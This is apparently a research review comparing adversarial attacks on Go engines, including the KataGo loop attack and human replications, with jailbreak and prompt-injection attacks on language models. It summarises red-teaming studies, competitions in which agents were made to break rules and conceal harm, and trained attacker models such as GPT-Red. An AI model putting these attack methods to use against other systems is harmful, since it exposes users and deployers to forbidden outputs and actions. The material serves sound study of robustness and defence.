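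### KataGo after May 2024

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. The project began releasing stronger 28-block networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because their modified software couldn't run them without extra work. Their experiments therefore didn't test how well the KataGo of 2025 or 2026 would withstand a newly trained attacker.

Its record up to that point gives some reason for doubt. By May 2024 KataGo had trained on loop positions for well over a year, and on the two latest attacks for about three months. Yet the attacker that beat it needed only 293 V100-days of additional training. Wang and colleagues had roughly estimated from the attack on the May 2023 network that a win rate above 90% might take 10,000 V100-days. The two figures involve different victims and win rates, but the gap shows how hard it is to predict how much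 compute an attack will need.

Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the engine took 282 V100-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that an engine might become robust if it trained against enough different attacks, and that the main obstacle is the compute needed to find them.

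## Human players who learned the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan amateur, learned the cyclic attack from the program's games and used it without computer help during play. Unlike the program, which is a narrow player, Pelrine is a good all-round player who also knows the attack. His games therefore help show whether an attacker has to be a narrow player or only needs to know the attack.

### Pelrine's games

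Pelrine's main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo bot on the KGS server that had no connection to the team. According to *Human games*, it was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot on KGS at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the one he lost, he captured the loop as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. With only 15 games, his true win rate could be as low as 68%, but a player of his level would normally lose almost every game.

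He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero in single games at 100,000 visits, which shows that he could win at this setting but not how often. The KataGo network was a newer one that Wu had trained for a tournament, and it was probably at least as strong as the one the program had learned to beat. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games.

Wang and colleagues divide Pelrine's plan, which is essentially the same as the attacking program's, into three steps: get the engine to form a loop around an "inside" group, surround the loop, and make the capture certain before the engine defends. Meanwhile, the player has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In his win over KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had set up the inside group by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the loop, and by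 move 122 he had surrounded the loop. KataGo resigned at move 210, when the loop's stones could no longer escape.

### Giving the engine nine stones

In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board to make the game more even. Pelrine gave these handicap stones to the bot. He tried three, five and nine, and won every time.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of two stones at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he won the deciding game by 11.5. Other professionals have done worse with the same handicap. According to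 an account in Lantz's *go lives*, FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent, won about 90% of its casual games against them.

The best human player needed two extra stones to compete with KataGo, but Pelrine, who is much weaker, beat a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A top human with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. The versions and time limits differed, but far too little to explain this result. The nine-stone game is better evidence of a flaw than the 14 wins, because nobody could win it through ordinary skill.

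The handicap also made the attack harder, since the bot's stones surrounded the inside group from the start. By move 141 Pelrine had closed a ring around the loop, but the ring was full of weak points. The bot could easily have saved its stones by making a safe shape inside the ring or capturing part of it. It did neither, and resigned at move 227.

### Other players and other engines

Wang and colleagues report that other people have reproduced the human attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. FineArt is closed-source, so its network was not available to train against. In a comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the team adds that a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo with a nine-stone handicap. The Go teacher Nick Sibicky had demonstrated the attack on YouTube by April 2023,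 in a video described in *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023).

Some of the people who tried it were much weaker than Pelrine. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, players worked out a method from the program's published games. One of them pointed out that capturing a loop was easy, but getting KataGo to build one was "another question". Another got KataGo to give up a large group but still lost, being too far behind on the rest of the board. A third then beat a KataGo bot that examined 50 positions a move. This was apparently the 5-kyu player (roughly ten ranks below Pelrine) whose success a commenter mentions in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. Fifty positions is below the level at which Wang and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman, but a 5-kyu player would normally still have no chance against it.

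### The later attacks

Pelrine also tried to copy the attacks that Tseng and colleagues trained against the defended engines.

| Attack | Engine | Engine's visits | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Won |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, all failed |
| Loop | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Larger loop | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
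| Loop | Transformer engine | 65,536 | Won; the easiest of these attacks |

Pelrine could set up the right shapes for the gift attack at 256 and 512 visits, but the engine never offered the gift. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the engine must search the area enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to detect the damage that follows. To keep that balance, an attacker has to control how highly the engine rates moves all over the board, which the trained attacker can do fairly well at 512 visits but a person apparently can't.

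Pelrine needed an extra trick to capture the loop that took more than 20 attempts. *Positional adversarial training*, the project's page on these games, describes how he made his last threat against the loop with a move that also had a natural purpose of its own, capturing a "tail" of stones attached to the loop. KataGo let him take the tail and then played elsewhere, missing its final chance to save the loop. The program he was copying doesn't seem to use this trick. It may exploit a subtler weakness in KataGo that he couldn't find in the program's games, in which case he compensated with ordinary Go skill.

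### Narrow knowledge without a narrow player

The program had played a million practice games against KataGo and could use KataGo's network during play. Pelrine had neither advantage and had to predict KataGo's replies the way any Go player does. From the program, he learned what the flaw was and a general way to exploit it.

This was enough to win, so an attacker doesn't have to be a narrow specialist. But skill still mattered. The LessWrong post describes a 6-dan amateur as about the equal of an international master in chess, and warns readers that they probably couldn't repeat what he did. The forum player who captured a large group had much of the right knowledge but not enough skill to win.

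General skill may also help a player use the attack against other engines. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, while the program won about 6% of its games against that engine. The comparison is rough because Leela Zero searched about ten times as many positions against the program. Still, a person who understands the trap's purpose can adjust when an engine replies in an unfamiliar way, whereas a program that has learned only KataGo's habits may not be able to.

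The gift attack is the exception because, at higher visit counts, it seems to depend on precise control that Pelrine couldn't learn from game records. At those counts, it may require a specialist closely fitted to its victim. The loop, by contrast, is a flaw that a person can understand as an idea and exploit in many positions.

### Who found the flaw

A trained specialist, not Pelrine, discovered the attack, after years of public play had produced no known exploit. One could therefore object that his games show only that people can copy a specialist.

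The objection is right about how people came to use the attack, but the weakness itself was not entirely unknown. In the thread about Pelrine's games, David Wu writes that he tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo when the problem with loops "was first found, in like 2020 or 2021", and that all of them misjudged the same positions. So a person had noticed the error without a trained attacker. But nobody seems to have had a reliable way to bring about such a position against an engine playing to win until the training provided one.

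Premature passing has a similar history. In the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), a former OGS moderator recalls a cheat who found a way to make a bot pass too early and used it from several accounts. The post doesn't name the bot's engine, which may not have been KataGo, but the story shows that a person can find this kind of flaw without training a program.

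Ordinary play was unlikely to reveal the loop attack. Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than one game in a thousand, and says that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. According to 羊城晚报, strong players also try to avoid fights with an engine, because when it leaves an unsettled group undefended, they are almost certain it has an answer ready. To discover the attack in a normal game, someone would have had to give up most of the board for a fight that KataGo appeared to be winning.

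The specialist was needed to find the method, or at least made finding it much faster. Once the games were public, people could copy the method with far less effort than it took to find, and use it without the specialist.

### A few teams against OpenAI Five

Another strong program did lose repeatedly to some opponents in public play. In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five, its program for Dota 2, a computer game between two teams of five. The program had just beaten the reigning world champions. It won 7,215 of its 7,257 public games, or 99.4%, and lost the other 42 to 29 teams, so some teams must have beaten it more than once.

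These totals don't show whether the repeat winners had found a flaw or were simply very good at Dota 2. Pelrine's handicap games do show that he won by exploiting a flaw. The Dota 2 result is consistent with people learning to exploit a fixed program in only a few days, but it is much weaker evidence that knowledge of a flaw decided the games.

### Is an engine that loses this way superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that an engine which loses to strong amateurs hasn't surpassed people. One commenter called this misleading because the humans were using a strategy that a KataGo-style program had found using a lot of computation. The post's author replied that a chess player who beats former world champion Magnus Carlsen with a prepared idea from a computer, a friend or an opening book has still won the game.

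The commenter thought the case would be different if the player could consult a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times. The author answered that nobody can memorize every possible continuation, so the computer has to provide something more general, which the player still has to apply to new positions, as with a human coach's advice. The author did accept that if some absurd pair of opening moves made Carlsen have a stroke, playing them wouldn't really count as beating him.

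Pelrine's wins are well short of that limit. They took a hundred moves or more of competent Go, and he had to adapt the plan in each game. It seems fair to say that he beat KataGo, but this doesn't make him, or people in general, better at Go than KataGo, which still defeats nearly everyone who plays it in the ordinary way. Shin's match also suggests this, since the best human player had a two-stone head start and still lost a game. According to 羊城晚报, he won the second game by protecting his early lead.

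Gleave and colleagues keep the word "superhuman" and say that such systems can have blind spots. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard called human robustness. Suppose an all-knowing observer can pick any moments in a game and have a person of ordinary skill choose the engine's moves there. The engine is human-robust if this person could not consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer chooses the moments so that the person doesn't need hindsight. "Consistently" rules out lucky guesses, and "intentionally" rules out beginners who waste moves capturing dead stones and happen to remove the ones an attacker needs.

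None of the engines they tested meets this standard, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could easily save the loop. KataGo is therefore usually superhuman, but not in its worst games. The LessWrong author is right that the wins count, but "no superhuman Go AIs" is too strong a conclusion. Usual strength matters most to someone choosing an engine to review their games, but KataGo's worst results would matter more if money or a title depended on it beating opponents who had studied the published attacks.

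## General capability and attack success in language models

In Go, a poor player can beat a superhuman engine by exploiting one flaw. But the models that are best at attacking other language models also tend to be the best at most other things.

Companies train language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making weapons. An attack, often called a jailbreak, is a message or conversation that gets a model to comply anyway. One language model can attack another this way, so researchers can pair attacker models with target models and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of tasks on which the attacker gets forbidden output.

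### More than 600 pairings

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attackers were open models from families such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and the targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 14 subject areas from mathematics to law. The attackers' scores ranged from 15% to 62% correct.

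Models with safety training usually refuse to attack other models, and these refusals would have hidden how good they are at it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore briefly trained every attacker further to remove its refusals. The extra training changed no attacker's MMLU-Pro score by more than 0.04.

The attackers all used the same four published methods. They had up to 25 tries at each of 50 tasks from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A separate model judged the target's replies afterwards, and a task counted as a success if at least one reply was harmful. For each pair of attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues kept the result of the most successful method.

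An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was above 0.84. Scores in the social sciences and related subjects, such as psychology, philosophy and health, predicted success better than scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness. This is plausible, but a multiple-choice test doesn't measure persuasion. All the correlations were also high, because capable models do better in nearly every subject.

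More capable targets were also harder to attack. The highest success rate any attacker achieved fell slowly as the target's score rose to 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly above it.

The experiment probably exaggerates both trends a little. Weak attackers sometimes failed to write a message in the required format, which counted as a failed attack, and the smallest models often became incoherent after the extra training. Some of their failures therefore had little to do with the target. Panfilov and colleagues also used only two of the four methods against closed targets, and only the strongest attackers used the better of those two. The best of two results tends to be lower than the best of four, so some of the most capable targets may look safer than they are.

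The same general pattern held when one method was tested on a second set of harmful requests. Every attacker did better on the new set, and the correlation between capability and success was 0.62, close to the 0.67 for the same method on HarmBench. Both are well below 0.84, so the relationship is looser for a single method.

### The capability gap and its curve

To compare attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues convert both scores to log-odds. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, then

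capability gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable. Log-odds stretch the scale near the top, where each improvement is harder. A model's log-odds rise by 0.54 when its score goes from 0.20 to 0.30, and by 2.50 when its score goes from 0.89 to 0.99.

They then fitted a separate line to the results for each target. The median line is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

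If attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is 0 and the log-odds of success are −0.79, or a success rate of 31%. If the attacker scores 0.50 and the target 0.80, their log-odds are 0 and 1.39, so the gap is −1.39. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives log-odds of success of −3.19, or a success rate of about 4%.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
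|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 83% |
| 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | −1.39 | 4% |
| 0.15 | 0.62 | −2.22 | 1% |

The formula closely resembles Elo's, with benchmark scores in place of ratings and a constant added. It has the same limitation: two attackers with the same MMLU-Pro score get the same prediction against a given target, even if only one of them has information about a flaw in that target.

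The curve fits reasonably well, with the capability gap accounting for about 60% of the variation in attackers' success against a typical target. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets also came close to the results for closed models from Google and OpenAI. The most effective of the four methods let attackers succeed across wider gaps.

Four early Llama models (the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) resisted attack far better than their benchmark scores predict, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median. Even attackers with much greater general capability often failed against them. Llama 2 is known for refusing even harmless requests, and the small Llama 3 seems to have been trained on examples of attacks. Later Llama models follow the general trend. Benchmark scores evidently predict resistance to attack poorly when a developer has put unusual effort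 into safety training.

### Every attacker was a generalist

The weakest attackers did worst against the strongest targets. They should have done well if attackers succeed because weak or strange opponents confuse a strong system, which was one of the two explanations from the Go games. These results are therefore good evidence against that explanation, at least for language models.

All the attackers were general-purpose models following instructions, not specialists, so the results are not evidence against the specialist explanation. The extra training removed their refusals but didn't teach them about any particular target. An attacker could learn from a target's replies within its 25 tries at a task, but it started the next task without that knowledge. Specialization was practically the same for every attacker, so the experiment couldn't measure its effect.

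The Go equivalent would be to have ordinary networks of different strengths play KataGo without training against it. The stronger ones would presumably do better, and the cyclic attack would never appear. General strength could correlate highly with success in this experiment even if a novice trained against KataGo would have more success against it than any of these networks.

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that if someone trains a weak model into a much stronger attacker, their framework may miss the improvement, because the model's MMLU-Pro score would hardly change. They add that models trained to attack one target have often done poorly against newer targets, as a narrow specialist would.

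### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used a much simpler set-up in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. Their attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each attacker received one set of instructions and then held ten-turn conversations with nine targets, without further help. The test used 70 harmful requests in seven categories. Three models, two of them also targets, scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5. Only a 5, given for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

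The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings. A typical attacker was much less likely to succeed against a typical target. The rates for individual attackers are 90% for DeepSeek-R1, 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for Qwen3 235B. These also appear to be shares of the 70 requests, counting a request if the attacker succeeded against any one of the nine targets.

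As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the same requests directly to the targets. The most compliant target, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring answer to only 3 of the 70 requests, so the conversations made a large difference.

General capability alone doesn't easily explain Qwen3 235B's low success rate, since it is a large reasoning model of the same generation as the others. It often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 also withdrew from some conversations once it recognized that it had succeeded. Hagendorff and colleagues had not removed the attackers' refusals, so their results reflect each model's willingness to attack and ability to stay in role, as well as its skill at attacking.

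Attack success varied even more across targets than across attackers. Claude 4 Sonnet gave top-scoring answers to 2.86% of the requests, Llama 3.1 70B to 33% and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. Llama 3.1 70B is older and much smaller than DeepSeek-V3 but was far harder to attack, which again suggests that a target's safety training can matter more than its general capability.

### Are human testers losing their effectiveness?

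Panfilov and colleagues used their curve to forecast that human red-teaming, in which AI companies pay people to attack models before release, would become less effective as models improve. If a human tester is like an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, the curve predicts success on 31% of tasks against a target with the same score, 11% against one that scores 0.95 and 2% against one that scores 0.98.

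Much of this decline comes from the choice of scale. Panfilov and colleagues also tried measuring the gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores, which fitted their data slightly better. By that measure, even a target with a perfect score would be only 0.11 ahead of the human, so the forecast decline would be small unless the curve were many times steeper. They preferred log-odds because they expect it to work better once more models score near the top, a reasonable guess that their data could not test.

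In public competitions, however, people still regularly break leading models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long public competition in spring 2025 to make AI agents break their own rules. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 leading models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people attacked 13 newer models by planting instructions in material such as emails and web pages. They succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.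 *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that humans consistently outperform automated methods in evaluations of leading models.

In both competitions, a model's capability was only weakly related to its robustness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported an R² of 0.097 for the 2025 competition in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Capability, as measured by a test of difficult science questions, therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI's figure and the competition's own analysis use the same data, so they shouldn't count as two separate findings.

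These weak relationships don't necessarily contradict the strong one that Panfilov and colleagues found. Their targets ranged from models with a billion parameters to the best closed models of the time, whereas the competitions mostly involved models near the frontier. When capabilities differ less, differences in safety training account for more of the results.

The success rates themselves are hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparing unlike things. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. The studies here count successes in very different ways:

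| Study | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Panfilov and colleagues | One harmful answer in up to 25 tries at a task | 31% for equally capable models, from the curve |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | A top-scoring answer to a request in any of 36 pairings | 97% |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | One attempt that makes an agent break a rule | About 3% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | One attempt that makes an agent do harm and conceal it | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |

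If attempts were independent, an attacker who succeeds on 3% of them would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries and a 95% chance in 100. The low rates in the competitions are therefore not evidence that people attack less effectively than the models in the other two studies.

The time an attack takes is a better test of the forecast. AISI's experts have found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they have tested. They needed 10 minutes to find one for one model, using an attack that was already public, and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later.

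General capability is probably not the main cause of this improvement, even though the pattern looks like the predicted decline. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on AISI's attacks, attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate programs that watch for harmful conversations. In one of his comparisons, the same testers needed about 5 hours to get a model to help with biological misuse, which the company had defended against heavily, and about 10 minutes to get the same model to help with other harmful requests.

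Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, also found that attack success can vary widely without any change in model size. They attacked one 8-billion-parameter model after successive stages of training, using one of the methods from Panfilov and colleagues' study and up to ten tries per request. The success rate was 100% before any training in how to respond to users, fell to 42% after a first stage that used example answers, and rose back to 79% after two further stages.

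Current models still differ widely in how well they resist attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports a July 2026 test of four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but an attacker could break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse had a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra.

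The forecast has so far been right that attacking the best-defended systems takes people much longer, but the evidence doesn't support its explanation that models become safe by becoming more capable than their attackers. Its assumption that an attacker's ability stays fixed is also doubtful. Panfilov and colleagues note that people carry what they learn from one task to the next, and Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defences have improved.

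### Attack and defence measured by compute

The two sides can also be compared by computing power. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) mostly attacked classifiers, which here are models that sort text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. The attackers were search algorithms that look for a short piece of text to add to an input. An attack succeeds if the model classifies the original input correctly but the altered one incorrectly. These algorithms have no general ability to measure, so their strength depends on their design and how long they run.

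Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. On film reviews, one algorithm fooled the smallest model (7.6 million parameters) almost every time and the largest (about 12 billion) less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Giving the attack more computation helped much more consistently, and success rose smoothly as computation increased. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a similar rise when a general-purpose language model not specially trained to attack made more attempts against a GPT-5 series model.

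Howe and colleagues defended their models with adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attacked a model and added the altered inputs to its training data. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust but used more computation overall.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much more an attacker must spend to keep its success rate at 2% while the defender trains for longer. The relationship is roughly

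attack compute = constant × (defence compute)^s

If s is 1, the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does. On the spam task, s was below 1 for every model size studied, so the attacker could match each doubling with a smaller increase. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would only have to double its compute when the defender quadrupled its own.

Larger models also raised the constant, so an attack needed more compute against the same amount of defence. If that continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. This extrapolates from fairly small models on a simple task, and Howe and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

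*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a later analysis of their data, offers some support. It found that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as model size to the power of 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much defensive training. Because the models were all trained on the same amount of text, their original training compute would rise about tenfold, so the defence would take up a smaller share of the total. Canale does not claim that this holds for today's leading models.

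How much a chatbot's size protects it depends heavily on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. A model with 7 billion parameters took 20 times as much computation to attack as one with 0.5 billion when the attack required access to the model's internal numbers, but only 2.8 times as much when the attack simply reused ready-made templates. Most of the 20-fold increase arises because a model 14 times as large takes more computation to run. When the same 7-billion-parameter model attacked every target, its success rate within ten tries fell only from 99% against the smallest to 97% against the largest. That fits the capability-gap curve in one respect, since none of these targets was much more capable than the attacker.

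Adversarial training also worked best against attacks like those the model had already seen. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on attacks that added text at the end of the input, then tested them with the added text in other positions. When the text was slightly before the end, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones lost much of theirs. When it was at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect any model, much as KataGo's defences failed against new versions of the loop.

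## Language models trained to attack other models

The capability-gap curve comes from tests in which every attacker was a general-purpose model, so it can't show how much a model gains from being trained to attack. Researchers can measure that gain by testing the same model before and after the training. Comparing the trained attacker with a more capable model without that training shows how much general capability the training can replace.

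### One model before and after training

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write attacks. They took the attack goals from garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for flaws, and kept some out of training. The attacker received a description of a goal and wrote one message. A target model replied, and a judge model decided whether the attack had worked. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output that contained no usable attack. Reinforcement learning then made the successful kinds of message more likely.

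On the goals used in training, the untrained model succeeded 33.89% of the time and the best trained version 85%. On the new goals, training raised that version's success rate only from 20.87% to 29.35%. Another version, which had trained against Qwen3-8B itself, reached 37.8%.

Going by the slope of the capability-gap curve, the rise from 34% to 85% on familiar goals is equivalent to raising an attacker's MMLU-Pro score from 50% to about 80%. The rise from 21% to 38% on new goals is equivalent to raising it from 50% to about 62%. These conversions are rough, because the curve comes from different attacks with up to 25 tries per task. But they suggest that training can replace a lot of general capability on familiar goals and much less on new ones.

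Some of the difference between familiar and new goals may come from how Padmakumar and colleagues measured success. They used a judge model for the familiar goals and garak's automatic detectors for the new ones. On some new goals, both the trained and the untrained model scored zero because the attacker's instructions no longer matched what the detector was built to detect. There are also signs of real overfitting. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some new goals peaked earlier.

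On familiar goals, attackers trained against other models carried over less well to a second target, Gemma-3-12b (a Google model with 12 billion parameters), than to Qwen3-8B. This pattern did not appear on the new goals.

This is a good test of what training adds, but not of whether a weak attacker can beat a strong victim, because one of the two victims was the untrained Qwen3-8B and the other was only one and a half times as large.

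### A small attacker against a larger victim

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) tested a more unequal pairing, training a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to attack one from the same family with 32 billion. The larger model was an agent that could use tools such as email and banking software in a simulated environment. The attacker could only talk to it. An attack succeeded if the agent took a particular forbidden action, which the simulation could check without a judge. Training took 156 hours of computation on A100 graphics processors.

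On 41 tasks that the attacker had not trained on, its success rate per attempt rose from 1.7% to 67.0%. The increase is so large partly because Nellessen and Kachman kept only tasks on which the untrained model had succeeded in at most 6% of attempts. Those failures were mostly refusals by the victim. The test tasks may also closely resemble the training tasks, since both came from a pool of 575 variations on a set of handwritten scenarios. Even so, the attacker learned to beat a model more than four times its size in most attempts at the test tasks.

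Nellessen and Kachman then tried a version of the attacker that sends a single message against eleven other victims. They compared it with the untrained model under two sets of instructions, one that simply stated the goal and one that also gave advice on attacking. These are some of the results:

| Victim | Untrained, goal only | Untrained, with advice | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (training victim) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
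| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not reported | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Training helped against eight of the eleven unseen victims and hurt against three. The measured effect depends heavily on the baseline. Nellessen and Kachman mainly compare against the advised model because the advice helped slightly against the original victim, but it lowered success against several others. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the trained model scored 28 points higher than the advised model but only 15 points higher than the model that was told only the goal.

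The trained attacker did much better against DeepSeek V3.1, a far larger model from another company, than against two other sizes of Qwen2.5. Neither general capability nor belonging to the same model family predicts these results well. Nellessen and Kachman suspect that models share weaknesses when their developers used similar safety training, which would explain the pattern, but they did not test this directly.

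### GPT-Red and the model it came from

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is a specialist but not a weak attacker. According to *GPT-Red*, OpenAI started with the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained the new model to attack GPT-5.5 and earlier models. This training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. None of the victims is therefore known to be larger than GPT-Red, and GPT-Red has had more training than the strongest of them.

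Its wins over those models are therefore unsurprising. A comparison with a frozen copy of GPT-5.5 is more useful because it shows the effect of the additional training on a model that was already very capable.

GPT-Red mainly carries out prompt injections, attacks that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads. One test used scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with GPT-5.1 as the victim. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it couldn't test its attacks on the victim, and much better when it could. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of trials. According to the company's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

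The human figure is less informative than the comparison with GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran its test on an internal copy of the competition, and people had made fewer attempts against GPT-5.1 than against the other models in the original competition. OpenAI also cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't.

In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each made three runs at ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. Both attackers had the same tools and could carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to find successful attacks. The comparison accounts for how much text each attacker generated, so GPT-Red's lead wasn't just a result of working longer. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the one from the competition scenarios.

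Unlike the Go attackers, GPT-Red trained against many models, some of which were learning to resist it at the same time. OpenAI also tried training attackers against a fixed victim, as in Go. These attackers did well mainly against that victim and were more likely to settle on a few similar attacks. OpenAI gives no figures for this experiment, but it is the closest match to the Go result in work on leading models.

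Training against varied opponents seems to have taught the attacker a more general skill. In a smaller experiment, later versions of an attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, including old ones. The Go attacker, by contrast, lost much of its success against the original KataGo when it trained against hardened versions. OpenAI also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against models that hadn't taken part, and some worked nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. A generally stronger attacker should do better against less capable models, but the earlier models may instead have been easier to attack because OpenAI had trained only the later ones against GPT-Red's predecessors.

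### A small specialist close to the leading generalists

Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen of NVIDIA presented a trained attacker at the Black Hat security conference on August 6, 2026, in a talk that Forkast lists as "Cost-Effective, Private, Frontier-Grade". Their work is the best evidence on how far training can make up for weaker general capability. They trained the attacker from Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model that has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time.

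They trained the model on about 5,000 examples from attacks on agents simulated by open models. The final training changed only 0.02% of the model's weights and took less than an hour on one machine. They then tested attackers on 30 agents and measured the share of vulnerable tools that each attacker exploited.

| Attacker | Vulnerable tools exploited |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, trained | 66.1% |
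| GPT-5.2 | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, untrained | 52.4% |

Training closed 13.7 points of the 15.8-point gap between the small model and Opus 4.5. With 30 victims, the remaining two points could easily be due to chance, and so could the trained model's three-point lead over GPT-5.2. The small model also costs far less to run. Lanyado and Cohen put an average scan at about 69 cents with a leading model and less than a cent with an open model of this size.

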